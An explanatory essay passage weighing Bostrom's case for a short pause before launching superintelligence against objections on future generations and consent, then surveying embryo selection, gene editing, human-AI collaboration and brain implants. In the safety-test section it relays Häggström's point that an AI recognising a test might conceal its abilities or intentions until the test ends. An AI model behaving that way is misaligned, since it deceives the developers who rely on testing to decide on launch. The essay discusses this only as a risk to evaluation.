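So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they put it into wide use. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing what it would be like, and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

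In Bostrom's illustrations, the risk falls at 70% a year for almost four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The first 16 months would cut the risk nearly in half. If such a system were five years away and the risk today were 50%, the best pause would be about 1.3 years. With a risk of 20% today it would be about nine months, and with 1% it would be best not to pause. Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since people who could also speed up the earlier stage often should, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

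The recommended pause is 1.3 years in many of his scenarios because he assumes that progress slows sharply at that point. If the useful period lasted five years, the recommended pause would generally be longer. His argument for pausing late is better supported than any particular length of pause, since engineers usually learn more from testing a real machine than from studying its predecessors. But a capable system might be dangerous before its wide release, as the 2026 testing incidents showed on a small scale.

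Safety tests let developers decide whether to launch based on results instead of setting a date in advance. In Bostrom's model, developers do not know how risky their system is, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk. People benefit on average in both scenarios because developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

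Bostrom's model assumes that test results reflect a system's real abilities and intentions. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a system able to recognise a test might hide its abilities or intentions until the test was over. A series of passes could then persuade developers to launch a dangerous system sooner. The tests would also struggle to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and the decision to launch could depend on that difference.

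Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For example, work could move to secret or military projects, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended. He prefers that a company with a lead over its rivals use some of that lead for safety, because such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. In early 2026 he put such leads at no more than a few months, which would be too short for most of the pauses that are optimal in his models. Longer pauses would need cooperation between rivals, perhaps through an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

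### Wealth against survival

Longer life does most of the work in Bostrom's argument. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should take for greater wealth alone. In his simple model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

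where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

If the yearly risk is 1%, the cost is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should use the AI. As they become richer, v rises because another year of life becomes more valuable compared with more goods, and they should stop when v reaches 10, where the cost equals the gain. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the start and they should never use it. Jones invented both risks for illustration, and nobody can currently measure the real risk well enough to tell whether it is closer to 1% or 2%.

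When people should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth declines, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| Value of γ | Best time to use AI, at 1% risk a year | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
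| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

In Jones's example with γ equal to 2, an average American's well-being is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Poorer people would accept more risk, since extra income would improve their lives more. For someone with half the average American consumption, v is only 2.5, so even a yearly risk of 2% would be worth taking at first.

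Longer lives can justify much larger risks. Jones notes that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction, because both concern years of life, and the value of extra years falls more slowly than the value of extra goods. His model and Bostrom's therefore agree that a singularity which made people rich but did not extend their lives would not be worth a large risk of extinction, at least if γ is 2 or more.

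Society can also pay to reduce the risk instead of accepting or refusing it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draws on a later paper about how much to spend. His earlier figures suggest spending a great deal. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of average consumption.

Pauses become more attractive in such models if safety improves during them. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) adds this possibility to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden disclosed an error in the code behind the results on pauses. In the corrected version, some pause is best in cases where it was not in the original. Conclusions about pauses can therefore depend on details that few readers would check.

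### Counting future generations

The balance changes if future people count as much as present ones. Bostrom himself argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technology by over 10 million years, because galaxies may remain habitable for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose 1% of it, which is no worse than a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing all of it.

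A rough count of lives shows how far apart the two views are. Suppose a successful launch would save the roughly 62 million people who would otherwise die in a given year. If only the present population counts, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. If they all count, a cut of about six in a billion is enough to justify the delay.

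Bostrom's 2026 paper is consistent with his earlier work, although many readers took it as a reversal. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book, he had already observed that the person-affecting view favours developing advanced technology quickly, because it might save people who would otherwise die.

The impersonal view does not support waiting forever either, because pandemics, wars and other dangers could destroy humanity during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching. Bostrom's threshold formula covers this case if m0 is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and m1 is zero. With an invented background risk of 0.2% a year, and a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, the threshold is about 0.9% and the wait is 18 years, much longer than 7.3 years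 but far short of millions. A delay of millions of years makes sense only if humanity is otherwise almost perfectly safe and waiting reduces the launch risk.

The most common objection to the 2026 paper was that it left out future people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. This is only partly right. On Bostrom's figures, they would have refused a gamble with a 1% chance of 1,400 years of life and a 99% chance of immediate death, because it averages only 14 years. They would have accepted a 5% chance, which averages 70 years. We would then very probably not exist, and most people would think that mattered.

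Defenders of person-affecting views can reply that creating happy people is different from making existing people happy, because someone who never exists is not deprived of anything. The future still matters, though, because many existing people care about it. As Jan Kulveit objected, people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end, and a count of healthy life-years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom answered that concern for parents and grandparents favors an earlier launch, and that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. Both points are fair, but neither shows that people are indifferent to extinction.

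Even modest concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the best wait before launch. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, their life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the best wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. People who expected to live for a thousand years would be giving up relatively little to make humanity much safer. Bostrom's recommendation of short delays therefore assumes both that existing people take priority and that they are unwilling to make this kind of sacrifice.

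### If success brings less than expected

Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would give everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Doubts about this figure matter less than they might seem to if only the average counts. Suppose success has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise brings 60. The average is still 194 years, and the limit on acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 79%.

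Unequal access weakens the argument more. If only 1% of people received the treatments and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would be about 54 years and the limit would be about 25%. The other 99% would share the danger and gain nothing, so any risk would be bad for them, even if the average can make it look worthwhile for humanity.

Some outcomes may also be worse than death. Several commenters on Bostrom's paper worried about permanent servitude under whoever controlled the superintelligence. If failure led to servitude instead of extinction, and that servitude were as bad as 1,400 years of good life would be good, the tolerable chance of failure would fall to about 49%. But a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all of humanity, and Bostrom points out that the tolerable chance of misalignment would then be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

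Another reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97% of people for certain and give the remaining 3% very long lives. Both give the same average life expectancy, yet almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. He is right that the cases differ, but in replying this way he concedes that raising average life expectancy is not enough to justify a risk.

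### Consent to a shared risk

A heart patient can refuse surgery, which risks only the patient's own life, but a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk of extinction on eight billion people. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who, unlike such a company, asks the passengers whether to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

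People have taken such a risk before without asking everyone it endangered. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". Those in charge went ahead with the test, and the rest of the world learned of the danger only later.

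People differ greatly in how much danger they would accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. If developers applied this limit separately to every new model, and each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. A limit on risk therefore has to cover the whole course of development.

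In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström calls the silence about consent in Bostrom's paper "shockingly elitist". He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey, and the answers might depend on people's age and health. Bostrom had already answered a similar objection from Kulveit, saying that a patient can make a better decision after someone has analysed the trade-offs, whoever has the right to decide. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery analogy still suggests that a favourable result would be reason enough to operate, even though no doctor may operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds.

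Häggström acknowledges that medical consent cannot simply be extended to the whole world. If every person had a veto, a single refusal could stop any project with global effects, including many that have made people healthier and richer. He therefore asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could organise such a vote, and elections have not yet been decided by this question. National governments could decide on behalf of their citizens, but the danger would extend to people in countries that had no say.

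A majority could also vote to wait while a dying minority wanted to go ahead. Those people would die during a delay they had not consented to, so supporters of a pause should not treat waiting as neutral. However, if people wait too long, the survivors can still change their minds and launch, whereas nobody would be left to reconsider a launch that killed everyone.

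## Raising human intelligence through biology

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people could use a halt in AI development to augment human intelligence. Some biological methods are already in ordinary use. Researchers usually report their effects in IQ points. The IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ tests don't measure judgement, creativity or persistence, but they allow rough comparisons between the effects of a drug, a year of school and a choice of embryo.

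### Education, nutrition and drugs

Education is the best-supported way to raise intelligence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 1 to 5 points, depending on the method. Studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer found a gain of about 2 points per year. These results mostly concern children and teenagers, so they are weak evidence for how further study would affect adults. Education may also improve particular skills more than general ability.

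Better nutrition helps most when a diet lacks something. Ming Qian and colleagues estimated in 2005 that children in severely iodine-deficient parts of China scored about 12 IQ points lower than children who had enough iodine. Iodised salt is a very cheap way to raise intelligence where diets lack iodine, but it does nothing for people who already get enough. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) gave 123 adults creatine supplements for six weeks. The gains were equivalent to about 1 IQ point on a reasoning test and 2.5 on a memory test, and neither was statistically significant.

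Stimulants also have small effects in healthy adults. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments in which people took a drug shortly before a set of mental tests. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved results by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12, while d-amphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ scale, the gains would be about 3 points for methylphenidate and 2 for modafinil, and they would last only until the drug wore off.

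These drugs may increase effort more than skill. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults puzzles that involved packing the most valuable combination of items into a bag with a weight limit. On stimulants, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but each move achieved less. Those who had done better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug.

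Such modest results have an evolutionary explanation. If a simple chemical change made people more intelligent without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. TsviBT calls this "Algernon's law" in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* and lists ways around it. For example, a change that uses more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce but hardly matters now. TsviBT, who campaigns for much stronger methods, dismisses drugs and brain training as "weaksauce".

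Genetic selection is another way around the law. People already differ in thousands of genetic variants that affect intelligence, and choosing among existing combinations does not require improving on the brain's design.

### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection for intelligence means using predicted intelligence to choose which embryo from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to implant. It doesn't alter any DNA, so the parents have a child they could have had anyway.

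1. A woman takes hormones that make many eggs ripen at once, and a doctor collects them.
2. A laboratory fertilises the eggs and grows the embryos for five or six days.
3. An embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo, and the laboratory reads their DNA.
4. A program gives each embryo a polygenic score, which is a prediction of a trait from the summed small effects of many genetic variants.
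5. A doctor implants the embryo with the highest score, and tries the next one if no pregnancy follows.

Geneticists estimate the effects of genetic variants by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. These effects are small. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Porneso (2026) gives the example of height, where a single variant typically adds only 0.1 to 1 millimetre.

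The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is

gain = m × r × s.

- m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of embryos. For ten embryos it is 1.54.
- r is the accuracy of the score, measured as its correlation with IQ. It is the square root of the share of variance that the score explains.
- s is the standard deviation among siblings' genetic values, on the IQ scale. It is 15/√2, or about 10.6, because the genetic variance among siblings is half that among unrelated people. (The accuracy r allows for differences that genes do not explain.)

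If a score explains 33% of the variance, r is 0.574 and choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 0.574 × 10.6, or about 9.4 IQ points. At 16%, r is 0.4 and the gain is about 6.5 points.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 16% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 15.3 |
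| 1,000 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 19.8 |

Each additional embryo helps less, because the best one so far becomes harder to beat. At 16%, going from one embryo to ten adds 6.5 points, and another 90 add only about 4 more.

The 33% column comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen estimated that common variants explain at least 33% of the variance in existing test scores, which limits what a genetic score based on them could achieve. Selecting among ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016 would have gained only about 3 points.

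Few patients have ten healthy embryos. Branwen puts the typical number at around five, and some of those are lost in freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. When Branwen modelled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients, the gain with the 2016 score fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. A score that explained 20% of the variance would raise these gains to roughly 1 and 1.7 points if the losses stayed the same. Porneso points out that selection is therefore a poor fit for infertile couples, the main users of IVF.

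### Why accuracy between siblings matters

A polygenic score can predict well in the general population for reasons unrelated to a child's own genes. If a variant is more common in families that can afford good schools, children who carry it will get higher test results on average, so it will raise the score even if it has no effect on the brain. Parents' genes can also influence how they bring up their children, whether or not the children inherit those genes.

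None of this helps in choosing an embryo, because all the embryos have the same parents and would grow up in the same home. Chance decides which variants each sibling inherits, so comparing siblings comes close to a natural experiment. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says this test is especially important for companies whose whole product is a comparison within one family.

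The historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, reports that the most recent score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. Using the sibling figure in the formula lowers the accuracy from 0.39 to 0.22 and reduces the expected gain by more than 40%.

Partners also tend to resemble each other in education and intelligence, a pattern geneticists call assortative mating. Their children therefore differ less from one another, relative to the population, than the formula assumes. If the parents' genetic values correlated at 0.2, for example, the genetic variance among siblings would be 40% of the population's instead of 50%, and the gain would fall by about a tenth.

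### The companies' claims

In 2024 the start-up Heliospect Genomics claimed it could raise a child's IQ by six points, and charged $50,000 to test 100 embryos, as Basile reported in *Increase a baby’s IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?* (2024). A rival, Herasight, has published more of its evidence. In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, its researchers test a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British database of DNA and health records.

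Among unrelated people, the score explained 16.4% of the variance on a short reasoning test. When the researchers compared siblings, its effect fell only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.36. Using 0.36 as the accuracy in the formula gives a gain of about 5.8 points from ten embryos.

Herasight argues that the true figure is higher because the test was crude. It had 13 questions and took a few minutes, so a person's result could vary a good deal from day to day. After correcting for this noise and adding data from a smaller American sample, the researchers put the accuracy at 0.45, which gives a gain of about 7.3 points. The correction is reasonable, because noise in a test doesn't change how much the children's actual abilities differ. But it assumes that the short test, once corrected for noise, measures the same general ability as a long one. The American sample gives this assumption some support,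 since those children took ten different tests and the results were similar, but it contained only 736 pairs.

Outsiders cannot check the score because Herasight has kept the exact method secret for commercial reasons. A journal still published a revised version of the study. All three reviewers had at first asked for the details, and the editor acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the accuracy figures without them. However, Herasight's researchers did repeat the main analysis with a weaker score built from public data.

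*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev in The Infinitesimal, is more sceptical. Gusev assumed that a genetic score based on common variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ between siblings, and calculated that selecting among ten embryos would yield a gain of about 6 points. He adds that when the same person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the scores differ by 8 points on average.

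Much of the disagreement between Herasight and Gusev is over whether to correct for noise. Without the correction, Herasight's score explains about 13% of the variation between siblings, just below Gusev's ceiling. The comparison with retesting is less damaging than it seems, because differences between two tests are random and cancel out over many children, whereas selection would raise the average.

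### Nucleus Genomics and the 14.3 points

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, introduced a set of models called Vitruvian. The company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, said they could "optimise" embryos' DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (InfoVaticana, 2026). The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026).

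Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the precise figure for ten embryos, 14.3 points, is the expected difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. The expected gain from selection is half that, about 7.2 points. Without scores, parents would in effect pick an embryo at random with respect to intelligence, so the gain should be measured from the average embryo. Because the normal distribution is symmetrical, that average lies halfway between the expected highest and lowest scores.

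The 7.2-point figure is consistent with the formula. Nucleus reports that its model explains about 19% of the variance, which gives an accuracy of 0.44 and a gain of 7.1 points. For five embryos, the company's gap of 10.8 points corresponds to a gain of 5.4 points. The arithmetic is correct, but the advertising makes the benefit look twice as large as it is.

According to InfoVaticana, the computational biologist Lior Pachter objects that the 10.8-point figure assumes no assortative mating, an assumption he considers false for cognitive traits and contrary to the scientific paper that Nucleus relies on. He is right about the direction of the error, but correcting it would reduce the gap by only about a point unless partners are much more alike genetically than in the example above.

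Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares Nucleus to Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, partly because geneticists have found no major genetic markers for intelligence. This argument is weak because many tiny genetic effects can add up to a useful prediction. The stronger complaint is that the prediction for any one child is poor. With a model as accurate as Nucleus claims, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would grow up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

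That uncertainty was the main issue when the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the US advertising industry, examined Nucleus's claims. On 11 September 2026 it concluded that the evidence did not show that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and recommended that the company change or drop such claims. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

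In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised against offering polygenic screening to patients, saying the evidence did not support its accuracy, safety or clinical value. It also considers selection for traits such as intelligence and height outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that the practice is being adopted faster than the evidence justifies. The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics does not recommend any clinical use of polygenic scores.

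These bodies are right that there is no direct evidence of benefit. Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 adult siblings but has not followed any children born after selection. The first baby from polygenic selection was born in 2020, so the method can't be tested in adults for more than ten years. The sibling studies make some average gain likely, but they can't show whether the procedure has unexpected effects.

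### Linked traits, ancestry and safety

A genetic variant that affects the brain may affect several traits, so selecting for one could change others. Earlier studies had linked variants for higher intelligence with autism and anorexia. Herasight's researchers checked for such effects on 20 psychological traits in several thousand American children aged nine and ten. Children with higher genetic scores for intelligence had fewer attention problems and fewer psychotic-like symptoms, and they did not have more autistic traits. This is reassuring, but the children were too young for most cases of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or anorexia to have appeared. The study also compared unrelated children, so better-off homes could explain part of the result.

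Gusev also describes a strange result from Alexander Young and colleagues (2022), who estimated how variants affect cognitive ability in the people who carry them, and separately how the same variants in parents relate to their children's ability. The correlation was −0.59, as if many variants that helped a child did harm when a parent carried them. Gusev doubts that the effects are really opposite and thinks it more likely that unknown biases distort the estimates. That is a reason to be cautious about any score built from them.

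The scores also work less well for people of non-European descent, because most of the DNA that researchers have studied comes from people of European descent. Herasight's score kept 64% of its correlation among African American children. Under the same assumptions, a gain of 7.3 points from ten embryos would fall to about 4.7. Merchant reports that the educational score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour.

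Time can weaken a score in the same way. Porneso imagines a score for educational achievement based on women in the sixteenth century, when hardly any had access to schooling, and argues that it would predict nothing today. UK Biobank's volunteers were mostly born between the late 1930s and 1970, and the embryos that parents choose now will grow up in a very different world.

For couples who already need IVF, testing the embryos probably adds little physical risk, since the laboratory removes only a few cells from each embryo's outer layer. Couples who could conceive naturally would take on the risks of hormone treatment and egg collection to raise their child's IQ by a few points.

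### Larger numbers and repeated selection

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2014) estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would yield a gain of 11.5 IQ points, and selecting the best of 1,000 would yield 24.3. Both figures assume a genetic score that explains half the variance in IQ, far more than any present score does.

Getting 1,000 embryos would require a new source of eggs. One idea is to turn skin cells into stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell, and grow eggs from those. Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan produced healthy mice this way in 2016. In 2025 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon made human eggs by a different method, replacing the nuclei of donated eggs with nuclei from skin cells. About 9% of the fertilised eggs reached the stage at which a clinic could implant them, and all had abnormal chromosomes.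 Each egg made this way uses up a donated egg, so the method would not supply eggs in large numbers.

Branwen suggests that selecting among hundreds of embryos could raise IQ by one to two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 points. The upper figure looks too high for intelligence alone. With 500 embryos and a polygenic score that explained 33% of the variance in intelligence, the formula gives a gain of about 18.5 points. To reach 30 points, the score would have to explain 87%.

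Shulman and Bostrom's more radical proposal repeats the selection over several generations in the laboratory:

1. Researchers collect embryos from many donors and choose those with the highest scores.
2. They turn cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine these to make new embryos, and select again.
4. After enough rounds, a doctor implants an embryo from the last generation.

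Each round of selection might take months instead of the 20 or 30 years of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130. Repeated selection avoids the diminishing returns in the table because each round combines the best variants from different embryos.

Predictions this large go far beyond the evidence. Geneticists estimate the variants' effects in people within the ordinary range of intelligence, and nobody knows whether those effects would still add up in someone with nearly all the favourable variants. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Selection can evidently take a trait far outside its original range, but fast-growing chickens also suffer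 from leg and heart problems. Chicken breeders could observe adult birds in each generation, whereas repeated embryo selection would skip dozens of generations of adults in which such problems might have appeared.

The immediate obstacle is making healthy cells. In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, TsviBT (2025) argues that the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, rather than the scores or the DNA. Eggs and sperm carry distinctive patterns of these marks, and an embryo with the wrong pattern may not develop into a healthy baby. TsviBT thinks solving this would take much less than a Manhattan Project, but as an advocate TsviBT has reason to be optimistic, and the problem remains unsolved.

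### Editing embryos and adult brains

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. It does not depend on the number of eggs, and it could add variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

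He targeted a single gene whose function biologists understood. Intelligence is much harder to edit because each variant has so little effect. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points (an invented figure), gaining 10 points would require 50 successful edits in the same embryo. Many of the variants in a polygenic score also have no effect themselves. They sit near an unidentified variant that does, and children usually inherit the two together. These variants are still useful for selecting embryos, but editing them would achieve nothing.

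Editing can also damage DNA. When Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tried in 2020 to repair a gene for blindness in human embryos, many lost a large part or all of the chromosome carrying the gene. Making fifty edits would create many more chances for such damage than making one.

Adults would have to wait about two decades for any of these methods to produce a grown-up researcher, so some advocates hope to alter adult brains directly. TsviBT describes two approaches:

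- **Gene editing in brain cells.** Doctors would have to deliver the editing molecules to a large share of the brain's cells without harming them. Many genes that shape intelligence do their work in childhood, so edits in an adult would have much less effect. TsviBT gives an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.
- **Transplanted neurons.** Surgeons would add more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. Nobody yet knows how to make neurons of good enough quality, and long-distance connections may limit thinking more than the number of cells does.

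Both proposals have the advantage that adults, unlike embryos, can consent to them. But neither has raised the intelligence of a healthy person, and TsviBT says the numbers in the accompanying comparison of methods are made up.

### What the law allows

Laws differ most on embryo selection. The sociologist Sam Trejo and the bioethicist Daphne Martschenko write in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that the leading companies are based in the United States because it has no rules on the practice. There is no agreed standard for how accurate embryo scores must be before a company may sell them, and little compels companies to reveal the studies behind their products.

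Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, but the bans have loopholes. British clinics may not choose embryos by predicted IQ, for example, but some couples have asked their clinic for the embryos' raw DNA data and sent it to an American company for scoring. They can then tell the clinic which embryo they prefer without saying why.

Embryo editing faces much tighter limits. Britain prohibits implanting an edited embryo. Since 2015, the U.S. Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving an edited embryo, so a company could develop the technique in the United States but could not legally test it in a pregnancy.

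## Joining human minds to machines

Embryo selection and editing could help only people not yet born, but machines already help adults, and the connection could become much closer. A person using an ordinary AI tool does their own thinking and consults the machine. A brain-computer interface, which passes signals directly between brain and machine, might let the machine take part in that thinking. Whole brain emulation would have a computer do all the thinking, by simulating one particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

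### AI as an outside tool

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers held that the address in the notebook is one of Otto's beliefs, because it does the same job as a memory. Their conditions were that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote down only what he already accepted.

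A chatbot meets these conditions less well than the notebook. Many of its answers are new to the user and some are wrong, so trusting it without checking would be a mistake. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe a narrower view, on which an enhancement has to change how a person's own mind or body works. A calculator gives its user the right answer without making them any better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller use the term "intellectual augmentation" for both tools and enhancements.

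Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If the results follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

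The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. In one experiment they covered then, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). Combining the two worked better for identifying birds in photographs. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they were right 90% of the time.

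The results depended largely on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This makes sense if people who are good at a task can usually tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it overrule some correct answers. People also accept wrong answers. Radiologists who normally read mammograms with about 80% accuracy dropped to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong result.

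If the pattern holds, human partners will make the results worse in more and more tasks as AI improves. Something like this happened in chess, where Vinge had hoped to see mixed teams. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at directing the machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner has very little to add.

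The evidence on this point is weaker than 420 papers might suggest. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues collected include the AI working alone. They also left out studies that had not yet passed peer review, so the newest models are probably missing. AI agents did most of the collecting, with small checks by the researchers. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation. A research project has many parts, so a person could still improve the result by doing the few that people still do better.

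Relying on AI may also weaken a person's own skills. In a logic-puzzle experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when asking cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker at the puzzles from the start, but the amount of reasoning people kept doing on their own predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help.

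Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned novice software engineers to work with or without AI, which avoids the problem of weaker people asking for more help. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that, among the 52 participants, those with AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not work significantly faster. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites similar randomised results for mathematics and reading, but cautions that none of this establishes a lasting loss of skill.

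Experienced professionals may be affected too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The clinics did not introduce AI at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it would do most harm when the AI fails, because people need the skills they have lost to notice its mistakes.

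### What brain implants can do

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses. An electrode inside the brain can pick up single neurons within about a tenth of a millimetre. An electrode on the brain's surface records the combined activity of thousands, and a cap worn on the scalp gives an even blurrier signal. Implants therefore provide the best data, but they can cause bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage, as Erler and Müller note.

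Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes how one implant turns attempted movements into text:

1. Electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, record activity while the participant looks at a keyboard and tries to move a finger up, move it down or curl it.
2. A program matches the pattern of activity to a letter. It needed as few as 30 practice sentences to learn a participant's patterns.
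3. A language model corrects the text by predicting which words make sense.
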